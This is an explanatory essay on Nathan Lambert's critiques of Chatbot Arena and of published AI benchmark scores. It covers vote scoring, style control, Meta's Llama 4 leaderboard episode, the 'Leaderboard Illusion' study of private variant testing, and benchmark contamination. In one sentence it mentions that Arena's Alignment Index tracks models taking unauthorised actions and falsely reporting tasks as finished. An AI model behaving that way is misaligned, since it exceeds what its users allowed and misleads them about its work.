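# Nathan Lambert's critique of Chatbot Arena and AI evaluation culture

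## What does Chatbot Arena measure, and whom did Lambert think it served?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question, read both answers and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking of AI models, which AI labs, researchers and news outlets have cited since 2023 as evidence of which model is best. LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, first ran the site. In 2025 the team turned it into a company, LMArena, which raised $100 million in seed funding and has since shortened its name to Arena.

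Nathan Lambert has written about the site for most of its existence, and he has a stake in it. Until 2026 he led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that releases its models openly. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions. He writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and wrote the *RLHF Book*, on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model towards answers that people prefer. Arena visitors have voted on his team's models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Ai2's OLMo 3 in December 2025 and OLMo 3.1 in January 2026.

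### From a vote to a score

Arena's *How It Works* describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site passes it to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The site reveals the names only after the visitor picks a winner, declares a tie, or calls both answers bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before the names were revealed.

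The operators then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a single number for its strength. The model assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their two numbers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post of August 2024, writes this as a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 for the chatbot on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for all the others, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand chatbot won. The fit finds the set of strengths under which the actual votes would have been most probable. On the chess-like scale that the site publishes, with R for a model's Arena score, the strengths translate into odds like this:

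P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A leads by 5 points, the exponent is −5/400, or −0.0125. Ten to that power is about 0.972, and 1/1.972 gives A a 50.7% chance of winning. If A leads by 100 points, the power is about 0.562 and the chance is 64%. The weaker model therefore still wins more than one vote in three, even though a 100-point lead looks large in a table.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the operators set the level of the scale by fixing one old model's score. In its analysis of votes from that spring and summer, LMArena (2025) fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 and scored the other models relative to it.

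A high Arena score therefore means that visitors to the site tend to prefer the model's answers to whatever they happen to ask. The site's founders wanted roughly that. In *Chatbot Arena*, a set of conference slides, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues name "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric. But a single score averages over very different requests. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) split the Arena's data by type of prompt and found that the rankings differ substantially between types. It also found that people often vote on problems where a preference is a poor guide to which answer is correct.

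### Lambert's essay of May 2024

Lambert (2024) set out his view in *ChatBotArena*, a year after the site opened. Although the piece has a reputation as a critique, he counts the Arena among the most successful projects in his field since ChatGPT, praises its plain interface, and values its public results. His gold standard is the private A/B test, in which a company serves two versions of a model to its real users and compares what happens. Most people outside the big companies have no such users to test on.

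Lambert calls the Arena "a living source of vibes evals", meaning that it collects people's impressions of models in use rather than results from a fixed test. His complaint is that this is rarely relevant, because he thinks "very, very few people" are in a business that needs it. His clearest example of a company that does need it is Meta, whose business depends on keeping people engaged in its apps. OpenAI needs it only to the extent that ChatGPT is its long-term strategy. If OpenAI plans to rely on contracts with businesses instead, he writes, it should not care about its Arena score. Chat companies can A/B test only their own models, but the Arena gives them early notice of which rival their customers might switch to. Lambert calls the site a luxury for everyone else. People who follow AI on social media, including him, use it as "an entertainment and market analysis service".

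Lambert bases this judgement on his experience of buying human preference data for RLHF, where controlling who writes the comparisons, and how, matters more than anything except the model used. OpenAI's published instructions to its labellers run to 16 pages, and newcomers to collecting this data should expect to discard about a third of it. The Arena asks its voters only to pick the better answer, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that it neither paid them nor required them to register. The prompts are just as loosely controlled. Many visitors type something like "What are you" to find out which model they have been given. Lambert's favourite example is a conversation in which a visitor asked Ai2's Tulu model whether quotas for women in management are morally right, and then immediately whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

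Lambert reports that in May 2024 the leaderboard covered 92 models and was based on more than 910,000 votes. LMSYS had released about 100,000 of those votes, from some 90,000 users. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with most other languages under 2%. This is a large public dataset, but Meta had bought more preference data for Llama 2 alone than the Arena had ever gathered. Lambert concedes that running the Arena to a buyer's standard would probably cost more than any public project could pay.

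To measure the harm done by careless voters, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) varied the share of arbitrary votes in a set of 55,000 that the Arena had released, and recorded how the ranks of three test models changed. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter for repeated prompts, which discards around 10% of votes, and another for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, which catches under 4%. Two months later it began removing voters with statistically unusual habits, and in May 2026 it corrected for a tendency, in one type of battle, to favour the answer on the left. These changes address noise and cheating, but they don't supply the voters a buyer of training data pays for, who have known expertise and a shared idea of what "better" means.

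Lambert also objects that a developer learns too little from the result. Launching a model into the Arena "feels like launching a model over the fence", because the developer gets a position on a list, perhaps a few times a year, and few clues about what to fix. This objection applies less now. Arena sells evaluations to labs and businesses that want help improving their products, though this mostly helps organisations that can afford it. Since November 2025 it has also published separate boards for occupational fields and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. These boards are a step towards the narrower slices Lambert wanted. His own default in 2024 was English prompts only, without short queries or ties.

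Lambert also thought the chats were too short. In 2024 a vote ended the conversation, so most of the data consisted of one question and one answer. He believed this made open models look better, because their makers lacked training data for longer exchanges. He built open models himself, so this criticism went against his own interest. The site was redesigned in 2025 and now lets people continue after voting, with a new pair of models each time. LMArena reported that about 70% of votes were still the first in their session, but counting the later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The length of a chat therefore seems to affect which model wins, much as Lambert suspected.

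The top models' scores are also close together. Lambert quotes a commenter who said that a 5-point lead is hardly better than a coin flip, which is consistent with the formula above. He adds that pointless prompts shrink the gaps further because they don't help voters tell the models apart. The top scores were still close two and a half years later. On the board of 22 October 2026, which LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* reproduces, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1517.2 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was tenth with 1495.6. That gap of about 22 points gives the leader a 53% chance of beating the tenth-place model in a direct contest. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores.

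This doesn't obviously count against the Arena, though. If ten models answer everyday questions about equally well, a ranking that barely separates them is correct. Readers are wrong to treat first place as a big advantage. Lambert advises developers to look at the released conversations and show them to the public-relations department when it asks for a higher rank.

### "You can't game democracy"

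The essay gives the opposing case one line, quoting the AI researcher Jim Fan, "You can't game democracy." A developer can train a model on the questions of a fixed test, knowingly or not, but can't train it on what thousands of strangers will type tomorrow. Lambert calls Fan's claim "mostly true" but says not everyone cares what Arena's voters are voting on.

An episode from the same weeks troubled him more. A model called "gpt2-chatbot" had appeared on the Arena without a named developer. Observers argued over whether it beat GPT-4, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about it. On 8 May, the day Lambert's essay came out, Willison (2024) reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that an error message had revealed the model was OpenAI's. By then the model had a new alias and appeared only in anonymous battles.

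Lambert saw clever marketing by OpenAI and worried about its effect on LMSYS, the team that ran Chatbot Arena. He clearly found it hard to criticise the team, whose sacrifices he admired, but he disliked seeing big laboratories in a position to "manipulate goodhearted academics", and he feared for one of the field's few remaining sources of clarity. He also reported the best counterargument, which was that the site lacked votes more than anything else, and LMSYS had told him the excitement brought in 5 to 10 times the usual number.

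That trade became routine. Arena now tells visitors that they may encounter unreleased models under codenames, and that companies test varying numbers of versions before one appears on the public leaderboard under its real name. The later disputes over Meta's Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) centred on such private variants.

### Style and substance

In the May essay, Lambert wrote that among models of GPT-4's class, style affects Arena votes more than the differences between the models do. This claim was tested over the next few months. People had accused Meta of "style doping" its Llama model by giving it a likeable personality, and Lambert found the complaint funny because Meta's business is pleasing people.

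In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and Arena voters placed it among the leaders. Lambert wrote about this surprising result on 31 July in a post titled *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. By late August the model was tied for sixth with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest version of Llama 3.1, two much more expensive systems that many users thought were better. LMSYS opened its August post with the questions people were asking about why GPT-4o-mini was so good and why Claude ranked so low.

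Its answer was style control. Alongside the strengths of the two models, LMSYS put four features of their answers into the regression: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature it took the difference between the two answers and divided it by their sum, so that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a ratio of 0.33) and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). After putting these ratios on a common scale, it fitted

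P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ_1·z_1 + γ_2·z_2 + γ_3·z_3 + γ_4·z_4)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, the β terms are the models' strengths, the z terms are the four style differences and the γ terms measure how strongly each of them sways a vote. Whatever part of a model's success the style terms can account for no longer goes into its β.

Length came out well ahead, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Put through the formula, one unit of extra length on the common scale lifts an even contest to about 56%, which is worth some 43 points of Arena score. Leading models often sit closer together than that, so Lambert's remark about style looks right, at least as a rough comparison. The ranks moved accordingly:

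| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, which is hard to reconcile with its overall rank staying at sixth. The two small models clearly fell. Formatting seems to have mattered more than length for GPT-4o-mini. Correcting for length alone moved it from sixth to eighth, and correcting for formatting alone moved it to eleventh.

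None of this settles whether style is a bias. Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a podcast interview with the site's leads, describes style control as "adjusting for human bias". LMSYS was more careful, acknowledging in its post that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation and that its analysis relies on observed votes rather than an experiment. If an answer is long because it shows its reasoning, correcting for length also subtracts some quality. Correcting for list formatting could do the same, since a person who asks for a packing list probably wants a list.

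Controlling for style has not so far brought arena votes closer to the results of ability tests, as it should if style merely hid a model's competence. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied Compar:IA, a French site similar to Chatbot Arena, and found that controlling for formatting lowered the agreement with all seven capability benchmarks it could use. Controlling for all its presentation features together lowered the agreement with six; the exception rested on only ten models. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran a small arena with ten models and 795 votes. Style control cut the gap between its best and worst models from 365 points to 208, but the correlation between human ratings and progress on benchmarks barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. There, too, lists and bold text swayed voters more than length did, the reverse of what LMSYS found in 2024.

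These samples are small, and a benchmark can't settle what makes an answer good, but they make it hard to regard the style-controlled ranking as the true one and the raw ranking as a distorted version of it. Lambert's approach of sorting readers by what they need works better. A company that sells a chat app should want the raw votes, because its customers will see the bold text and the lists. A company that feeds a model's output into other software has good reason to prefer the style-controlled ranking, and by his argument of May 2024 perhaps no reason to look at either. A few weeks after style control arrived, Lambert (2024), in *Artifacts Log 4*, still called the Arena, "despite its flaws", the place to go for how models would do on easier real-world tasks.

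LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and emotional tone in April 2025. By October 2026, the style-controlled ranking was the default view of the main text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference. Arena still publishes scores without style control for text, images, documents and web search. It made the ranking without style control the default again for search in August 2025, after noticing that style affects votes differently there.

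## Did the Llama 4 case and the "Leaderboard Illusion" study show that the ranking was gamed?

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download and run. It advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, which put the model second on the leaderboard. People who tried Maverick through other services soon noticed that it behaved quite differently from the model on the Arena. Meta had stated in its announcement that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which it had not released.

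Two days later, in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called Meta "sneaky" and the results in its chart "fake". His main objection was that Meta had withheld the model it based its marketing on, which he considered "a major slight to Meta's community". He also found the Arena version's character "juvenile", and said he had seen other open models get worse at maths and coding when their developers chased Arena votes. He thought the downloadable model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

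This fits his defence of Meta in 2024 against the charge of "style doping" its models to please users, which he doesn't retract in the 2025 post. This time, though, nobody outside Meta could run the model the voters had liked. "Fake" is still a bit strong, because the votes were genuine and Meta did mention the experimental version, though only in passing. But Meta was misleading when it used the score to promote a different model.

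LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its policies and add the publicly released version of Maverick to the site. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It was 35th when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later that month.

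Style control, the Arena's correction for length and formatting, would not have caught this. The Decoder reported that the correction moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, while the released model was some thirty places lower. Either Meta's tuning had made the answers appealing in ways the correction didn't measure, or the two versions differed in more than style. The answers in the published battles were long and heavily formatted, and they used plenty of emoji, which the correction did not yet cover.

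Other tests support Lambert's kinder view of the released model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on the page *Llama 4 Maverick*, which is respectable but well below second.

Zuckerberg's account is the best evidence of what happened. In a passage that Willison quoted on 1 May, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". He offered this as a reason to distrust leaderboards, less than a month after Meta had used one to launch the model. His account also weakens Jim Fan's claim that "you can't game democracy", because a developer that knows what sort of answer voters like doesn't need to know the questions in advance.

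So Meta gamed its own entry, in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether the ranking as a whole was gamed is a harder question, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* tried to answer at the end of the same month.

### Twenty-seven names for Llama

Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and one, Noah A. Smith, was at Ai2, Lambert's employer at the time. According to Willison, the project grew out of a complaint the researchers made to the Arena's organisers in November 2024 about differences in how often models appeared. During those discussions, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants at once.

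To find the private variants, the researchers collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to name their developer. Replies from models with names like "kronus", "polus" and "gaia" identified them as Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main board, plus 16 more from Meta on the board for images. Such replies can be wrong, and a few of the attributions rest on a single one, but many replies support most of the Meta attributions. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper, and the abstract there still gives the number 27 but refers to Meta as "one provider".

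Lambert (2025) commented briefly on the study in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a post about a flattering ChatGPT update, where he listed it as background reading. He described it as research on companies that exploit the site's lack of openness "to potentially boost their scores", and added that LMArena had replied in several ways to clarify matters. His description emphasizes the companies' conduct more than the site's openness, much like his worry in 2024 about big laboratories and goodhearted academics. The word "potentially" is apt because the private scores were never published, so outsiders could not tell how much the testing had helped.

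### What the best of N is worth

If a company tests N variants and publishes only the highest score, part of that score may be luck. The clearest case is one in which all N variants are copies of the same model. For evenly matched battles, the standard error of an Arena score after n votes is about

347.4 / √n

points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of N such scores will on average exceed the true one by 6.3 times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 50 identical copies is therefore about 14 points too high, enough to turn an even contest into one that the model appears to win 52% of the time.

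Singh and colleagues used a rougher approximation for the maximum, √(2 ln N), and got 17.7 points. In its reply to the study, Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. These figures are close enough that the size of the boost from luck is hardly in dispute. The boost also shrinks as new votes come in. If a model collects another 3,000 votes after its release, the lucky votes are only half of the total, and the 14 points fall to about 7.

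Real variants are not copies, however. Developers change the training data or the settings, and some versions turn out better than others. As an illustration, the study's appendix gives the variants' true scores a standard deviation of 20 points. Splitting the expected gain into luck and real advantage then gives the following, again with 3,000 votes per variant:

| Variants tested | Identical copies: luck | Differing variants: real advantage | Differing variants: luck |
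|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

With a spread that wide, nearly all of the gain is real, in the sense that Arena voters would keep preferring the chosen variant however many more votes they cast. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note on the simulation, makes this objection, arguing that the researchers confused luck with the choice of a better model and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

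Chatbot Arena's operators disputed a claim that the simulated gain was 100 points or more. The May 2025 version of "The Leaderboard Illusion" still gives 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but 50 points for 20 variants in the body and appendix. The appendix's formula supports the lower figure, yielding 51 points with a 20-point spread. The higher figure would need a spread of about 47 points and looks like a leftover from the first version. The NeurIPS slides by Singh and colleagues describe the simulation without giving a point figure. The 50-point figure is better supported, but it still depends on a spread that the researchers assumed rather than measured.

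The operators were right about luck, but their defence doesn't answer the complaint about fairness. A company with 27 attempts can overtake one with a single attempt even if its models are worse on average. The ranking would then put the two published models in the correct order but be misleading as a comparison of the companies. The defence also assumes that the company releases the version it picked. Meta didn't, so fresh votes on the experimental Maverick could not have shown how good the downloadable version was.

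"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a private test of two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. They scored 1069 (± about 21) and 1052 (± about 22), with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the scores show no real difference. That is correct, since the copies were identical. The test shows that noise alone can move a model past four others, which is a good reason to check the margins but weak evidence of cheating.

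Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored further apart, at 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlap slightly, but overlapping margins don't rule out a real difference. If these are the usual 95% margins, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so there was probably some real difference for a developer to exploit.

The effect of hidden testing also depends on how similar the variants are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Their calculation is for fixed tests, on which related variants tend to miss the same questions. On the Arena, different visitors test each variant with different prompts, so the chance variation in the variants' scores is probably closer to independent.

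Their remedy would work for either kind of leaderboard. An operator would ask a company how many candidate models it had and request a record showing that it had settled on them before seeing any scores. The operator could then publish how many hidden attempts a lead would survive. The first-place lead on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests, would survive 13 to 17 attempts if the variants were only moderately alike, but not 27. Hidden testing was seldom the main problem on that leaderboard, because 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers were too small to be statistically meaningful even without it.

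### Who could test, and who got the data

Arena denied that it had favoured anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, some of those nine were submitted for the study, and Cohere had never tested any private models before. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

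In its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this plain. All providers may well have had permission, but apparently not all of them knew it. The operators also wrote that they had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick, in second place that same month, was an exception.

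Both sides accept that some models appeared in more battles than others. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On 31 January 2025, an unreleased Google model called "enigma" took part in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers collected. On the best day they recorded for Ai2's OLMo 2, it took part in 5 of 151. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. This policy is reasonable for a chat site but less suitable for a scientific instrument, and it gives the companies already in front the most information about what voters ask.

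That information has some value because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained one of Cohere's smaller models three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the improvement on Arena prompts did not carry over to that test.

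Arena objected that ArenaHard is not the Arena, since it has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. The researchers seem to have accepted the point. Their first abstract described the 112% as a gain "on the arena distribution", and the NeurIPS abstract attributes it to ArenaHard. We don't yet know whether the same training would win over human voters. Some gain is likely because ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the Arena's, but that agreement was found across models in general and might not hold for one trained on Arena data. GPT-4o, which judges the answers on ArenaHard, also has preferences that differ from those of human voters.

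The complaint about retired models met the least resistance. The site officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, with open models somewhat more affected than proprietary ones. Dropping models from battles can distort scores as well as hide models. If visitors start asking more coding questions, a good coding model that no longer gets battles keeps the score it earned when they asked fewer. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

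The evidence shows that the rules gave large companies advantages that most readers of the leaderboard didn't know about. It doesn't show how much those advantages changed the ranking. Measuring that would require the scores of the variants that the companies threw away.

### New rules and paying customers

The study ends with five recommendations. The Arena should keep the score of every tested variant public, limit the number of private variants per company, and retire models by clear rules that treat open and proprietary ones alike. It should also choose battles that reduce uncertainty in the scores, and publish which models it tests, which it retires and which it shows most often.

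Arena adopted some of these proposals. Besides marking retired models, it said it would label a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Meta's 27 variants would have triggered the label. A company that tested 10 identical copies, with 2,000 votes each, could still expect the best score to be about 12 points too high, and could publish it without the label. Arena's operators set no fixed limit on variants and did not agree to publish the discarded scores. The Decoder quotes them defending private testing by saying that if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

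During these same weeks, the Arena was turning from a university project into a company, and its business has since become much broader. Since March 2026 it has converted 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted those votes. More votes make the scores less noisy, so there is less to gain from picking a model that scored well by chance. Voters in the converted chats favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, a new bias that Arena now corrects for.

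Arena's newer boards rely less on visitors' taste. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using evidence from the work itself, such as whether people download the files or have to correct the model. The Alignment Index followed in October and tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished. Using emoji is unlikely to help a model much on either board. However, these rankings depend more on Arena's own definitions, and Arena rewrote two of them within a fortnight that autumn, including one that had given no credit to models that got things right the first time.

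Arena addressed its notes on both changes to "the community and our customers". Some of those customers build the models Arena ranks, which gives it a conflict of interest like that of credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they rate. There is no evidence that payment has changed a score. The big developers, including Meta, still take part. Arena added Meta's Muse Wonder Full to the coding board on 19 October 2026 and to Agent Arena a day later. The public changelog gives the date each model was added, but not how many private variants its developer tried first.

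## Why does Lambert distrust published benchmark scores, and what open tools does he want?

Most numbers in a model announcement come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the company that built the model usually runs them. Lambert distrusted these scores before he wrote his essay on the Arena. In the December 2023 Interconnects post *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, he mocked an exchange over the general-knowledge test MMLU. Google had launched Gemini with a chart that put its largest version, Gemini Ultra, above OpenAI's GPT-4, although the two scores came from different prompting methods. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded with a more elaborate prompting method that put GPT-4 ahead by 0.06 points. But Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra, so it couldn't test Gemini with the same prompts. Lambert wrote that without a fair comparison,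 the numbers were "marketing, not science".

A reader replied that closed evaluation code was a bigger problem than closed models. That seems right, and Lambert's later writing moves toward this view. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a widely used open evaluation tool, share his view of the incentives. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), they call evaluations "advertisements" and complain that developers evaluate their own models.

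Lambert made a partial exception for OpenAI and Anthropic because he thought people who mainly wanted to build good models still had power there. In 2026 he still called the two companies "pretty fair". But when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* considers the choice not unreasonable, but notes that many readers thought Opus was well ahead of the GPT-4 then in use.

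By March 2024 Lambert had a broader account of what had changed, arguing in Interconnects' *Evaluations* that evaluation now depended on trust as well as performance. By performance he seems to mean how much a test can reveal. NIST, the US standards agency, had plenty of trust but little technical lead, and companies lost trust as they tried to make money from AI. He thought people trusted Chatbot Arena because a non-profit ran it, an advantage it has since given up. His example of an organisation with both qualities was Ai2, his own employer, which is a reason to discount the example somewhat.

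Lambert also pointed out that evaluation had become expensive. Researchers used to run tests at negligible cost on the machines they trained with. By 2024, one run of AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers, cost $5 to $15, and human testing cost far more. In *Lecture 12* of his 2026 course on RLHF, he cites an estimate that a thorough run of modern agent tests can cost over $100,000. The two figures cover very different amounts of testing, but most outsiders who might check a company's claims cannot afford the higher one.

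### Scores without their settings

Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand*, published in October 2024, explains how an honest team can still produce a misleading score. A score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples in it, the answer format and the method of extracting the final answer. Labs use tests mainly to choose between training runs, so their engineers adjust these settings until a test separates the runs clearly. The lab later publishes its score without all the settings, and another lab publishes a score on the same test using different settings.

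Labs also don't disclose which tests they trained towards. MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, both come with training questions. A model trained on those questions may get the same score as one trained on general mathematical text, but the second model's score is better evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems. Lambert doesn't regard training on those questions as cheating in itself. In the lecture he calls it "a rational choice" for a lab that isn't using the test to track its progress.

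Lambert admits that some of this rests on rumour, particularly the claim that labs write special prompts for important tests. He also credits OpenAI with publishing some of its prompts and Meta with documenting how to reproduce its results. But the settings clearly affect scores. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, using two common prompt styles. In the first, the model rates the text of each possible answer, and in the second, it sees lettered options and picks a letter. Switching from the first to the second raised Mixtral 8x7B from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered Falcon-7B from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the same as guessing. Llama 2 7B's score barely changed, so its lead over Falcon grew from 3 points to 17. These are old models, but a company could still have published either score without reporting anything false.

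### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score even when every setting is public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes several ways this happens. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web. Online quizzes reuse benchmark questions, and blogs and research papers quote them as examples. A developer who trains on web text can collect these questions unintentionally.

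Most of Lambert's examples are accidents of this kind. OpenAI's PRM800K, a dataset for training models to judge the steps of a mathematical solution, contains questions from the MATH test. As he explains it, OpenAI wasn't using that part of the test for evaluation. Other developers then "unintentionally cheated" by training on PRM800K and reporting MATH scores.

A stranger case involved his own benchmark, *RewardBench*, which tests reward models. These models score a chatbot's answers during RLHF in place of human judges. Each test item has a prompt and two answers, and the reward model should prefer the better one. In 2024 Lambert learned that developers had trained some of the benchmark's top-ranked models on a Skywork dataset that overlapped with the test. He traced the overlap to data made with Magpie, a method that gives a chatbot an empty conversation template so that it writes the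 user's question itself. Llama 3.1 405B had apparently reproduced RewardBench prompts this way, with direct matches of up to 13 words.

Lambert published his check as *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, so 13 is simply the longest run it searches for. The matches themselves can be much longer. A shared passage of L words contains L − n + 1 runs of n words, and adding these up for every n from 7 to 13 gives

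7L − 63

matches. The top score of 2128 is therefore what an unbroken passage of 313 words would produce, leaving out one-letter words, which the script ignores. It also searched the other sources in Skywork's dataset, so that passage need not have come from Magpie.

His counts total 673 matches, but this overstates the number of separate leaks. Seven consecutive shared words are enough for a match, and 297 of the matches are in coding questions spread almost evenly over six programming languages, which suggests that the same problems recur in each. Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts, but said he was far from proving it. He flagged the affected models on the leaderboard and released a cleaned dataset. Skywork removed the overlapping examples from its next version, according to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*.

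While investigating, Lambert found a mistake of his own. His team had built part of RewardBench from an older benchmark, LLMBar, without realising that some of LLMBar's prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. Anyone who trained on data derived from Alpaca had therefore also trained on a little of RewardBench. Only 36 of the 673 Skywork matches are in the LLMBar parts. But keeping RewardBench out of the training data would not have prevented this overlap, because the prompts were in circulation before RewardBench existed.

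The paper *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Lambert's team at Ai2 looked for leaked test questions in the training data for its Tülu 3 models. The team used n-gram matching to find runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or word fragments) that appeared in both the test and the training data. A question counted as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell within runs that also appeared in the same training prompt. If a training set overlapped with more than 2% of any test, the team dropped the whole set or, where that would have noticeably hurt the model, only the overlapping examples.

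It removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a popular maths dataset, because of overlap with MATH, and 3.5% of the coding dataset Evol CodeAlpaca because of overlap with HumanEval, a programming test. Repeated cleaning slightly lowered the model's scores, so a developer that skips this work saves effort and gets slightly better scores.

N-gram matching can catch a maths problem in which only the numbers differ, as long as enough of the wording survives, but it misses a thorough paraphrase. If someone replaces every eighth word of a question, no run of eight remains and the measured overlap falls to zero. The Tülu team also tried comparing meanings with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, but found it hard to tell a true paraphrase from a question on a similar topic. Even exact matching can fail. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of Ai2's later tool, decon, failed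 on two reading-comprehension tests because of how it processed their format.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured what such filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's open training data for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test question that could still teach a model to solve it. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. They also found that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team, which had reported ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error. Since Lambert's own colleagues missed this, outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's claim that it has decontaminated its data unless they can search the data themselves.

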